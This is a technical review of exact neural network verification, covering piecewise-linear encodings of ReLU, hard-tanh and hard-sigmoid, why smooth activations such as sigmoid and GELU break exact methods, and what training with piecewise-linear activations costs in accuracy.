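# Piecewise-linear surrogates for smooth activations in exact neural network verification

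## Why exact verifiers need piecewise-linear networks

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region, or finding an input in that region on which it doesn't. Testing cannot prove this, because even a small region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points. Exact verifiers, the most thorough kind, divide the network's behaviour into a finite number of cases in which everything is linear, then solve each case with linear programming. This works when every operation in the network is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of finitely many flat pieces. But many networks contain operations with curved graphs, such as sigmoid, tanh, GELU and softmax. One solution is to replace the smooth network with a piecewise-linear surrogate, either in the proof alone or in deployment as well.

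### Networks and the verification question

Each layer of a feedforward network takes the vector h from the layer before and computes σ(Wh + b). Training has fixed the weights W and biases b, and the activation function σ acts on each entry (each neuron) separately. The expression Wh + b is affine, that is, linear plus a constant. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, point out that without a nonlinear σ the whole network would collapse into a single affine map. The nonlinearity makes the network useful but also hard to verify. Without it, as *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes, each question about the outputs would be a linear program, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints and can be solved in polynomial time.

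The most common piecewise-linear activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which returns positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises in an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and tanh has the same shape between −1 and 1. GELU is x·Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It looks like a ReLU with the corner smoothed out.

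A verification problem consists of a network f, a region of inputs and a linear condition on the output. The verifier must decide whether every input in the region produces an output that satisfies the condition. In the standard example, local robustness, the network correctly assigns an image to class i, and each pixel may then change by at most ε. The verifier maximises f_k(x) − f_i(x), the lead of a wrong class k over the right one, over all the permitted images. If the maximum is negative, no permitted change can make k score higher than i. If it is positive, the maximising image is an adversarial example. The constraints on the pixels are linear, with two inequalities for each pixel, so the only difficulty in the maximisation comes from f.

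Other properties concern safety more directly. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs. One property was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead under specified conditions.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, so even a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. An exact (or complete) verifier is sound and, given enough time, either proves the property or returns a true counterexample, which is a concrete input in the region whose actual output breaks the condition. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) instead counts wrong answers in either direction against soundness and uses completeness to mean only that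 the algorithm is guaranteed to terminate, but a verifier with both of those properties is also exact in the sense used here. Incomplete verifiers reason about a set of outputs larger than the real one. If that larger set satisfies the condition, the property holds, but otherwise the property could be true or false. In practice, an exact verifier that hits its time limit also leaves the question open.

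### One ReLU, two linear cases

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is linear programming in which some variables must take whole-number values. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode a ReLU in it as follows. Let x be the neuron's input and y its output, and suppose that x lies between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0. Add a binary variable a, which is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive, and require

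y ≥ x,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ x − l(1 − a),  y ≤ u·a.

When a = 1, the third inequality becomes y ≤ x. Combined with y ≥ x, this gives y = x, and y ≥ 0 then restricts this case to non-negative inputs. When a = 0, the last inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ x restricts this case to inputs of zero or less. The four inequalities therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the neuron is stable, meaning that it stays on one linear piece throughout the input region, and it needs no binary variable. Interval arithmetic can compute the bounds by propagating the input region through the layers. Solving small linear programs is slower but gives tighter bounds.

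A small example network has one input x between −1 and 2, two hidden neurons p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 1), and output y = p − 2q. The input of p ranges from −1 to 2 and the input of q from −2 to 1, so both neurons are unstable and the encoding has two binary variables. Fixing their values gives four cases.

| p | q | Inputs in this case | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
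| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x | 1 |
| active | active | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | 2 − x | 1 |
| inactive | active | none | – | – |

The last case is empty because no x is both at most 0 and at least 1. In the other cases the output never exceeds 1, which proves the property y ≤ 1. The property y ≤ 0.9 is false, and x = 1 in the same table is a counterexample.

Branch-and-bound, the method inside MILP solvers, is designed to avoid listing every case. It first lets each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into one linear program and enlarges the set of possible outputs. For a single ReLU, the enlarged set is the triangle described by Ehlers (2017) in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, with y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l). In the example, this permits p = 4/3 and q = 0 at x = 1, so the first bound on the output is 4/3, too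 loose to prove y ≤ 1. The solver then branches on p. With p inactive, the output is at most 0. With p active, p equals x and the relaxed program gives a maximum of 1 without branching on q, so two branches complete the proof.

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which decide whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution, use the same split. One such solver, Reluplex, searches for a counterexample with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. It represents each ReLU by an input variable x and an output variable y, and lets them temporarily violate y = max(0, x). When a pair violates this equation, the solver adjusts one of the two variables. In the experiments of Katz and colleagues, it split the search into an active and an inactive branch only after five such repairs to the same pair. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was frequently enough for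 the tightened bounds to fix the rest as active or inactive.

In the worst case, every unstable neuron doubles the number of combinations, so n of them give 2ⁿ linear programs. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which would give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs if all were unstable. Finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete and proving that none exists is coNP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth on every instance. On one ACAS Xu property, Reluplex needed a total of more than 1.5 million splits and about four and a half days of computing for the 41 networks it finished, and it timed out on four more.

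The difficulty of verification, though, depends far more on how many neurons need a case split than on how many the network has. Tjeng and colleagues verified properties of networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, because most of the neurons were stable on the small regions being checked and so needed no split. On one handwritten-digit classifier trained for robustness, their solver explored fewer than two search nodes per image on average. When they computed the bounds over the whole space of images, rather than just the neighbourhood of the test image, the average rose to about 650 nodes and the solving time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

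### Where smooth activations break the method

Exact verifiers rely on the remaining problem being linear once the solver has fixed the case for every neuron. This is no longer true if a sigmoid replaces a ReLU, because the sigmoid's graph is curved on every interval, however finely the solver divides its input range. A linear program cannot contain the constraint y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Tanh, which is a ratio of exponentials, and GELU, which contains Φ, an integral of an exponential, have the same problem. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. This adds a further complication, since every output depends on every score.

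A solver can instead bound the curve. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a simple version for the sigmoid. It marks the points −1, 0 and 1 on the input axis and, for inputs between two neighbouring points, allows any output between the sigmoid's values at those points. For inputs between 0 and 1, for example, the output may be anything from 0.5 to 0.73. Proofs under this encoding are sound because the allowed outputs include the real ones, but counterexamples may not hold for the real network. For inputs between 0 and 0.5, the sigmoid stays below 0.7, since its value at 0.5 is about 0.62, but the encoding allows an output of 0.73. Running the real network shows that this counterexample is false, and marking an extra point at 0.5 removes it.

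Splitting the input range into smaller intervals does not always settle a property. Suppose a network has two sigmoid neurons and outputs σ(x) + σ(−x). The output equals 1 for every x, so the property "the output is at most 1" is true with a margin of zero. A solver that bounds each neuron separately with straight lines gets an upper bound slightly above 1 on any interval of positive width. Splitting the interval shrinks the excess but never removes it, so the solver never finishes. The ReLU counterpart, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) ≤ x, also has zero margin, but checking the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 proves it. The sigmoid example is contrived and easy to prove with algebra, but an exact verifier must decide every property it is given. True properties with tiny positive margins are also slow to prove, because the solver needs many splits to bring the excess below the margin.

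Nobody knows whether a better algorithm could restore the guarantee. Isac and colleagues proved that deciding all verification questions for networks built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and one logarithmic activation is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem. That problem, open since the 1950s, is to find an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers written with addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still lists its status as unknown. Berarducci and Gallinaro's *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026) gives a new proof that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials, and D'Aquino and Eterović's *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* still assumed it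 in November 2026. Even a proof of the conjecture would show only that an algorithm exists, not that it is practical for verification.

Verification of sigmoid networks becomes decidable if every constraint is relaxed by a small fixed amount δ. *Verisig* (2018), a method for verifying systems with neural network controllers, relies on this result. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a robust version of verification is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and GELU, the same complexity class as the search for a counterexample in a ReLU network. The obstacle is therefore the requirement of an exact answer for the exact smooth function. Solvers that bound smooth functions directly give up either exactness or guaranteed termination. The early ones were also limited to small networks, and Ehlers cites experiments with 6 and 26 nodes.

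### Three uses of a surrogate

Anyone who wants the full guarantee needs a piecewise-linear network. The most direct way to get one is to (a) train and deploy a network that uses piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, hard-tanh or hard-sigmoid in place of smooth ones. If a smooth network already exists, one option is to (b) convert it, typically by replacing its activations with ReLU and training a little longer, and deploy the result. Another is to (c) keep the smooth network in service and verify a piecewise-linear approximation of it.

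Under (a) and (b), the verifier examines the same network that users will run. Changing the activation may reduce accuracy, but any proof applies directly to the deployed network, except for the effects of rounding. The encodings describe arithmetic on real numbers, while computers use finite precision, and Albarghouthi cites work in which networks verified over the reals turned out not to be robust at the level of bits. This problem affects all verified networks, with or without a surrogate.

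Only (c) raises the question of whether the proof transfers, because the verifier proves a property of the stand-in while the smooth network makes the decisions. If the stand-in satisfies a threshold by 0.02 and the smooth network's output can differ from the stand-in's by 0.05, the proof doesn't show that the smooth network satisfies the threshold. Similarly, an input that violates the property on the stand-in may not violate it on the smooth network, so one has to run the smooth network on that input to check.

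## Hard-tanh, hard-sigmoid and how exact solvers encode them

Networks built for exact verification can use any of a few standard piecewise-linear activations. In the table, clip(z) limits z to the range from 0 to 1.

| Activation | Definition | Breakpoints |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU | max(γx, x), with 0 < γ < 1 | 0 |
| Hard-tanh | −1 below −1, x from −1 to 1, 1 above 1 | −1 and 1 |
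| Hard-sigmoid, slope 1/6 | clip(x/6 + 1/2) | −3 and 3 |
| Hard-sigmoid, slope 0.2 | clip(0.2x + 0.5) | −2.5 and 2.5 |
| Unit step | 0 below 0, 1 from 0 upwards | 0 (a jump) |

Hard-tanh and hard-sigmoid replace the S-curves of tanh and sigmoid with a straight ramp between two flat pieces. Libraries use different slopes for the hard-sigmoid ramp. PyTorch's *Hardsigmoid* has slope 1/6, for example, so a proof about a network that uses it doesn't apply if the network is deployed with slope 0.2.

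### How far they are from the smooth functions

The gap between tanh and hard-tanh is largest at x = ±1, where it is 1 − 0.762 = 0.238. For x between 0 and 1, hard-tanh returns x, so the gap is x − tanh(x). Its derivative, tanh²(x), is never negative, so the gap grows until x = 1. For larger x, hard-tanh stays at 1 while tanh keeps rising towards 1, so the gap shrinks. By symmetry, the same holds for negative x. Similar calculations give the other rows below, where SiLU is the smooth activation x·σ(x).

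| Smooth function | Usual replacement | Largest gap | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | hard-tanh | 0.24 | x = ±1 |
| sigmoid | clip(x/6 + 1/2) | 0.07 | x ≈ ±1.3 |
| sigmoid | clip(0.2x + 0.5) | 0.08 | x = ±2.5 |
| GELU | ReLU | 0.17 | x ≈ ±0.75 |
| SiLU | ReLU | 0.28 | x ≈ ±1.3 |

These gaps are too large to expect a trained network to behave the same after the functions are swapped. At x = 0.75, GELU returns 0.58 and ReLU returns 0.75, almost 30% more. ReLU is at least as large as GELU at every input, so the errors all have the same sign. If a neuron in the next layer adds 100 such outputs with weights of 0.1, its input can shift by as much as 1.7. Those weights were trained for the smooth function, so a network that uses the replacement has to be trained with it from the start or retrained after the swap. If the smooth network has to stay in use, its surrogate needs more segments than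 these functions have.

### The cost of a second breakpoint

Two ReLUs reproduce hard-tanh exactly:

hard-tanh(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1.

Hard-tanh can be written as ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1. Below −1, both ReLUs are zero and the result is −1. Between −1 and 1, only the first ReLU is active, and the result is (x + 1) − 1 = x. Above 1, both are active, and the result is (x + 1) − (x − 1) − 1 = 1. The same construction gives hard-sigmoid with slope 1/6 as (ReLU(x + 3) − ReLU(x − 3))/6, and *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026) uses it to clip a number to any range. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) extends the idea to functions with any number of pieces, so a solver that already handles ReLU networks needs no new kind of constraint.

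This encoding of hard-tanh uses two binary variables per neuron, one more than a ReLU needs. As in the earlier example with two ReLUs, one of the four combinations is impossible, so three cases remain. In the worst case, 20 unstable hard-tanh neurons therefore produce 3²⁰ combinations, about 3.5 billion, compared with about a million for 20 unstable ReLUs. The difference can be much smaller in practice, because a neuron needs all three cases only if its input range contains both breakpoints, which are 2 apart. On the small regions typical of local robustness, many hard-tanh neurons should have narrower ranges than that and need no more cases than a ReLU.

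Treating the two ReLUs separately also weakens the linear relaxation that branch-and-bound solves first. Suppose x ranges from −2 to 2. At x = 1, the usual triangle relaxation allows the first ReLU to output 2.25 instead of its exact value of 2, and allows the second to output 0. The relaxed output can therefore reach 1.25, although hard-tanh never exceeds 1.

An alternative is to encode the neuron as a single function with one binary variable per piece, exactly one of which equals 1. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) gives this encoding for any number of segments. For a hard-tanh neuron with input bounds L < −1 and U > 1, the constraints that select the piece are

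z₁ + z₂ + z₃ = 1,  L·z₁ − z₂ + z₃ ≤ x ≤ −z₁ + z₂ + U·z₃.

For example, when z₂ = 1, the second line becomes −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. Further inequalities set the output to −1, x or 1, depending on which zᵢ equals 1.

SMT solvers can split on the pieces directly. *Marabou 2.0* (2024), the successor to Reluplex, does this for clip functions such as hard-tanh, as well as for ReLU, leaky ReLU and sign. It can also output a proof that other software can check, but not for clip functions. Someone who needs such a proof could rewrite each clip as two ReLUs, for which Marabou can produce one.

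### Computing the exact output set with stars

MILP and SMT solvers search for an input that violates the property. Reachability methods instead compute the set of all outputs the input region can produce, then check whether any of them are forbidden. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) extends an existing reachability method for ReLU networks, giving full details for leaky ReLU, hard-tanh, hard-sigmoid and the unit step.

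The method stores sets as stars. A star has a centre c, a matrix V whose columns are directions, and a list P of linear inequalities on a vector of coefficients α. It contains every point c + Vα for which α satisfies P. The two operations that a piecewise-linear network needs take little computation in this format. The algorithm applies a layer's weights W and biases b by replacing c with Wc + b and V with WV, without changing P. It restricts the star to one side of a breakpoint by adding an inequality to P.

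At a hard-tanh neuron with input x_j, the algorithm cuts the star into up to three smaller stars:

- Where x_j is below −1, the output is constant, so the algorithm sets row j of V to zero and entry j of the centre to −1.
- Where x_j lies between −1 and 1, it changes nothing.
- Where x_j is above 1, it again sets row j of V to zero, and entry j of the centre becomes 1.

For hard-sigmoid, the two constants are 0 and 1. On the ramp, the algorithm multiplies row j of V and entry j of the centre by the slope, then adds 1/2 to that entry of the centre. It discards any empty star and passes the rest to the next neuron. After the last layer, the union of the remaining stars is exactly the set of possible outputs. If a star contains a forbidden output, the coefficients α at that point identify the input that produces it, and this input is a true counterexample.

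For example, a network might have one input x between −2 and 2 and two neurons, hard-tanh(x) and hard-tanh(x + 1). The first neuron splits the initial star into three at x = −1 and x = 1. The second neuron bends at x = −2, which is the edge of the input range, and at x = 0, which is inside only the middle star. Only that star splits again, so there are four stars in total, although two neurons with three pieces each have nine combinations.

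In the worst case, the number of stars still grows exponentially. *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) extended the method to arbitrary piecewise-linear functions, and a neuron whose activation has n pieces can split each star into as many as n. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, so their limit is 2³⁰⁰ stars, but the largest count Antal and colleagues reported for them was about 1.3 million, which took 37 hours to compute.

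An over-approximate version keeps a single star by replacing each activation's graph with the smallest convex region that contains it. For a hard-tanh neuron whose input ranges from l < −1 to u > 1, this region has four sides. Two lie on the lines y = −1 and y = 1, and the other two run from (l, −1) to (1, 1) and from (−1, −1) to (u, 1). The proofs are still sound as long as the region contains the whole graph. One hard-sigmoid formula in the 2023 paper doesn't meet this condition. With breakpoints at ±3 and an input between −4 and 0, it limits the output to 0, but hard-sigmoid returns 0.5 at x = 0. The 2025 version corrects the formula.

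The exact method is still in use. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) uses NNV, a verification tool that offers exact star-set analysis for piecewise-linear layers and two over-approximate variants.

### Four benchmarks

Antal and colleagues tested both versions on the ACAS Xu networks, eight networks that keep a drone hovering at a set altitude, a thermostat controller, and a classifier that tells rocks from metal cylinders by their sonar echoes. Each run had a time limit of 48 hours. In the table, ACAS Xu times are averages per network, and "unsafe" means the exact method found a real violation.

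| Benchmark | Exact | Over-approximate |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 1 (45 networks) | 45 proved; 35,245 s | 0 proved; 2,293 s |
| ACAS Xu, property 2 (36 networks) | 2 proved, 31 unsafe, 3 timeouts; 44,716 s | 0 proved; 2,316 s |
| ACAS Xu, property 3 (42 networks) | 42 proved; 279 s | 29 proved; 12 s |
| ACAS Xu, property 4 (42 networks) | 42 proved; 98 s | 32 proved; 11 s |
| Drone (8 networks, 2 properties each) | 9 proved, 3 unsafe, 4 timeouts; 0.1–2,632 s | 0 proved; 0.1–66 s |
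| Thermostat (2 properties) | 1 proved, 1 unsafe; under 0.1 s each | 1 proved, 1 undecided; about 0.1 s or less |
| Sonar, inputs changed by up to 0.01 (4 cases) | 2 proved, 2 unsafe; 4–206 s | 1 proved, 3 undecided; 0.2–0.4 s |
| Sonar, inputs changed by 0.001 or less (12 cases) | 12 proved; 0.1–4 s | 12 proved; 0.1–0.4 s |

The exact runs used eight processor threads and the over-approximate runs used one, so the difference in computation is larger than the difference in running time. The extra computation helped most on the harder questions. The over-approximate method proved nothing on ACAS Xu property 1 or on the drone networks. The unsafe thermostat property required the controller to switch the heater off between 22 and 23 °C. The exact method found an input on which the controller leaves the heater on, and running the network on that input confirmed the fault.

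These results provide little evidence, though, about how much computation hard-tanh and hard-sigmoid require. The ACAS Xu and drone networks contain only ReLUs, and the thermostat adds a unit step at the output. None of the four benchmarks contains hard-tanh. Hard-sigmoid appears only on the sonar classifier's output neuron, followed by a unit step. If the step's threshold is strictly between 0 and 1, the two functions together compare the neuron's input with a fixed number. In the 2025 version, Antal and colleagues also ran their general algorithm on ACAS Xu, but with the same two-piece ReLUs. It produced the same star counts and verdicts as the ReLU algorithm in all 90 runs and was noticeably slower in some. They therefore did not test how quickly the number of stars grows in a network with hundreds of three-piece neurons.

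### A tighter encoding for staircase functions

Every piece of hard-tanh and hard-sigmoid is either flat or has one shared slope, which helps MILP solvers. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022), in *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*, call such functions staircase functions. ReLU and the unit step also qualify, as do the many-stepped activations of quantized networks, which store numbers in a few bits. Leaky ReLU does not, because its two slopes are different and nonzero.

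The encoding with one binary variable per piece has a loose linear relaxation. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette replace it with the tightest possible relaxation of a single neuron in these variables, which is the smallest convex set that contains every valid combination of the neuron's inputs, output and binary variables. They use each input from the previous layer separately rather than only the weighted sum, which makes the set smaller.

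Describing this set in full can take exponentially many inequalities. For a ReLU, the number doubles with each additional non-zero weight. The solver therefore starts with a few inequalities and adds others only when its current solution violates them. For a staircase function with k pieces and n inputs, Anh-Nguyen and Huchette find a violated inequality in time proportional to n log n + max(k, n). They also show that a continuous function with k pieces is a sum of at most k staircase functions, so the method extends to leaky ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, though it then takes more computation.

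Their tests used handwritten-digit classifiers with 512 hidden neurons and quantized activations. In the hardest setting (32 pieces and the largest perturbation), a quick incomplete check proved 44 of 150 images robust with the tighter encoding and 33 with the standard one, taking 1.4 and 1.1 seconds per image respectively. The gains in exact verification were modest. With 4 pieces and the smallest perturbation, both encodings solved all ten test images, and the tighter one needed about a quarter fewer search nodes but slightly more total time. In the other five settings, both hit the time limit of two or three minutes, but the tighter encoding always left a smaller average gap between the best solution found and the proved bound, for example 9.3% instead of 11.4%. With only ten images per setting, this is weak evidence of a speed-up, and hard-tanh was again not tested.

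A MILP encoding of the unit step allows both 0 and 1 at the jump, because non-strict linear inequalities describe only closed sets. Proofs remain valid, but a counterexample located exactly at the jump could be false.

### Functions that only look piecewise linear

Some activations have simple pieces but are not piecewise linear. Hard-swish, a substitute for SiLU that takes less compute, is x·clip(x/6 + 1/2). Between −3 and 3 it equals x²/6 + x/2, which is quadratic. Squared ReLU, max(0, x)², is also quadratic for positive inputs. Gated units, common in language models, multiply two signals computed from the same input. Even if both signals are piecewise linear, their product is generally quadratic. The product stays piecewise linear if the gate takes only fixed values, such as 0 and 1, because multiplying by a constant keeps each piece linear.

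With these functions, fixing the case of every neuron leaves quadratic equations such as y = x² or y = uv instead of a linear program. Verification becomes a mixed-integer quadratically constrained problem, which is non-convex, so a local optimum may not be a global one. Adding layers keeps the problem in the same class because each layer's output can have its own variable.

Networks with hard-swish or multiplicative gates are, in theory, easier to verify than sigmoid networks. Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and order, so an exact verifier for quadratic activations exists. But general algorithms for such statements are far too slow for networks of useful size. Practical solvers bound each product with straight lines, as they do a sigmoid, and stop at a numerical tolerance. Marabou 2.0 also bounds products of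 two variables but has no case split for them. An exact MILP or star-set verifier therefore needs a surrogate for these networks, just as it does for sigmoid networks.

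## What training with piecewise-linear activations costs in accuracy

Image classifiers trained with ReLU from the start usually lose less than one percentage point of accuracy compared with the best smooth alternative, and sometimes lose none. Language models tend to lose more, and in the one study below that compared two model sizes, the gap was wider for the larger model. There is very little evidence on hard-tanh and hard-sigmoid.

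### Image classifiers

Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, trained several architectures with different activations to find out why so many neurons in ReLU networks output zero. Krause (2026), in *Geometric Monomial (GEM)*, proposed a new smooth activation and ran ReLU, GELU and SiLU as baselines, with three random seeds each. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over seeds where available. An epoch is one pass through the training data. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

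| Network and data | Training | ReLU | GELU | SiLU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, CIFAR-10 | 5 epochs | 46.6 | 51.1 | 49.8 | Shvetsov and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | epochs not stated | 93.8 | 94.1 | 93.3 | Shvetsov and colleagues |
| MaxViT-Tiny, ImageNet | 60 epochs | 69.6 | 70.3 | 69.4 | Shvetsov and colleagues |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 10 epochs | 99.23 ± 0.04 | 99.19 ± 0.06 | 99.19 ± 0.03 | Krause |
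| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 200 epochs | 91.38 ± 0.16 | 91.90 ± 0.10 | 91.97 ± 0.19 | Krause |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 200 epochs | 92.46 ± 0.20 | 92.44 ± 0.32 | 91.77 ± 0.24 | Krause |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 200 epochs | 67.50 ± 0.52 | 67.54 ± 0.32 | 67.23 ± 0.55 | Krause |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 200 epochs | 68.58 ± 0.35 | 69.57 ± 0.36 | 68.20 ± 0.15 | Krause |

Krause compares activations in four settings on ResNets, which are convolutional networks with shortcut connections around their layers. GELU beats ReLU by 0.5 and 1.0 points in two of them, more than the spread over seeds, and is level with it in the other two. SiLU is just as smooth as GELU but scores below ReLU in three of the four. On ResNet-18 and MaxViT-Tiny, a vision transformer that also contains convolutions, ReLU falls between GELU and SiLU. Those two results have no reported spread, and gaps of 0.3 and 0.7 points could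 be partly due to the random seed. An earlier ablation for ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network whose design borrows from vision transformers, also found GELU and ReLU level on ImageNet.

The fully connected network is the exception, with ReLU 4.5 points behind GELU. It has no normalisation layers, so it resembles the small networks that exact verifiers handle best, such as those of ACAS Xu. But it was trained for only five epochs, and the gap may exist only because the GELU network learns faster at the beginning. Krause's MNIST network, which is also small and unnormalised, has no such gap, though MNIST is easy enough that every activation scores above 99%.

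ReLU also did worse at generating images. Shvetsov and colleagues trained a small image generator, DiT-S/2, on ImageNet and scored its images by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). With the same modified normalisation, the GELU version scored 48.2 and the ReLU version 51.4. With standard normalisation, the ReLU version produced blurred backgrounds.

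### Language models

The usual score for a language model is its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model whose loss is 0.03 higher than another's gives the correct token about 3% less probability, as a geometric average. Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, and Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained models with over a billion parameters to study sparsity, the share of neurons that output zero. The table compares the losses of these models with those of smaller ones.

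| Model | Training | ReLU | GELU | SiLU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, 29M parameters | 3M tokens of Wikipedia | 6.690 ± 0.045 | 6.688 ± 0.040 | 6.696 ± 0.026 | Krause |
| GPT-2, 124M | 41M tokens of Wikipedia | 4.352 | 4.301 | 4.413 | Krause |
| GPT-nano, 124M | 7,168 steps on web text | 3.290 | 3.260 | – | Shvetsov and colleagues |
| Gated model, 1.5B | 30B tokens of web text | 2.255 | – | 2.240 | Cetin and colleagues |
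| Gated model, 1.5B | 47B tokens of text and code | 2.161 | – | 2.122 | Lomeli and colleagues |
| Gated model, 3B | 80B tokens of text and code | 2.043 | – | 1.974 | Lomeli and colleagues |

Losses are comparable only within a row, because the data and tokenisers differ between rows. Krause's BERT models had barely begun to learn, and their losses differ by less than the spread over seeds. On GPT-2, the differences are many times larger than the spread, and ReLU does worse than GELU but better than SiLU. In the larger models, SiLU does better than ReLU. These models trained on roughly a thousand times as much text as Krause's GPT-2 and use a gated design, so they are the better guide to large models.

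The GPT-nano scores for ReLU and GELU come from single runs. Three runs of another activation in the same setup differed by up to 0.018, so the gap of 0.030 is probably real but not precisely measured. The two studies at 1.5 billion parameters found gaps of 0.015 and 0.039, and neither reports repeated runs. Cetin and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 46.4% for ReLU and 47.1% for SiLU on question-answering and reasoning tasks. Lomeli and colleagues found average scores across twelve benchmarks of 44.1 and 45.4 for the smaller model, and 48.6 and 51.5 for the larger.

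A developer could try to close such a gap with longer training. *Training nGPT* (2026) estimates, for a different architecture, that a 1% difference in loss is worth about 20–25% of pretraining speed. At that rate, the gaps for GPT-nano (0.9%) and Cetin's model (0.7%) would each correspond to very roughly a fifth of the training run. The 3.5% gap in Lomeli's larger model would take far more training to close. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic in *ReLU Strikes Back*. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with ReLU, GELU and SiLU, found very similar performance, and argued that slightly longer training would make up any remaining difference. Their argument fits the smaller gaps in the table but not the one at 3 billion parameters.

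Even with ReLU, none of these language models is piecewise linear. Their attention layers contain softmax, their normalisation layers divide each vector by a measure of its size, and the gated models also multiply signals together. The table therefore measures the performance lost when one component is made piecewise linear, not when the whole model is made suitable for an exact verifier. MaxViT-Tiny isn't piecewise linear either, because it also uses softmax attention. The ReLU ResNets are, because batch normalisation uses fixed statistics after training and becomes an affine map.

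Removing the gate appears to have little effect on accuracy. Cetin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter ReLU model without gates, widening its hidden layers to keep the number of parameters the same. It averaged 46.6%, against 46.4% for the gated version. They caution that a difference might appear with longer training.

### Why ReLU falls behind

Suppose a neuron receives a signal h through a weight w, has total input z and outputs y = σ(z). Gradient descent changes w in proportion to

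∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂y · σ′(z) · h,

where L is the loss. For ReLU, σ′(z) is zero whenever z is negative, so a training example that leaves the neuron inactive does not change its weights. If z is negative on every example, the neuron is dead. Gradient descent can then revive it only indirectly, by changing earlier layers until some example gives it a positive input.

Lomeli and colleagues separated the effect of ReLU's flat negative side from that of the positive side, where SiLU curves and ReLU is straight. They trained two hybrids, each with one half of ReLU and one half of SiLU.

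| Negative inputs | Positive inputs | Loss, 1.5B | Loss, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | SiLU | 2.122 | 1.974 |
| SiLU | x | 2.124 | 1.980 |
| 0 | SiLU | 2.151 | 2.033 |
| 0 | x | 2.161 | 2.043 |

Replacing ReLU's negative half with SiLU's closes more than 90% of the gap at both model sizes. The hybrid still has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from 1/2 to 1, so in these models ReLU's corner does almost no harm, and most of the loss comes from its flat negative half.

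This is encouraging for verification, because a piecewise-linear function can have corners without having a flat side. Leaky ReLU has a nonzero slope on both sides and still needs only two cases per neuron. Lomeli and colleagues describe it as inferior to SiLU but did not test it. A closer approximation of SiLU would also follow its negative half, which dips to −0.28 near x = −1.3 and then climbs back towards zero. With breakpoints at about −5, −1.3 and 0, such a function would need up to four cases per neuron. None of the studies above trained a network with one, so its accuracy is unknown.

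Training also pushes neuron inputs towards the flat, negative side of the activation. Shvetsov and colleagues prove that, in a randomly initialised ReLU network, the gradient at an active neuron's input is positive on average, so gradient descent lowers that input. The proof is exact for squared error and approximate for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. This happens because an untrained network's output is unrelated to the target, so shrinking the output reduces the average error, and lowering the inputs of active neurons shrinks the output. After training, 71% of neuron inputs were negative in the fully connected ReLU network and 89% in GPT-nano.

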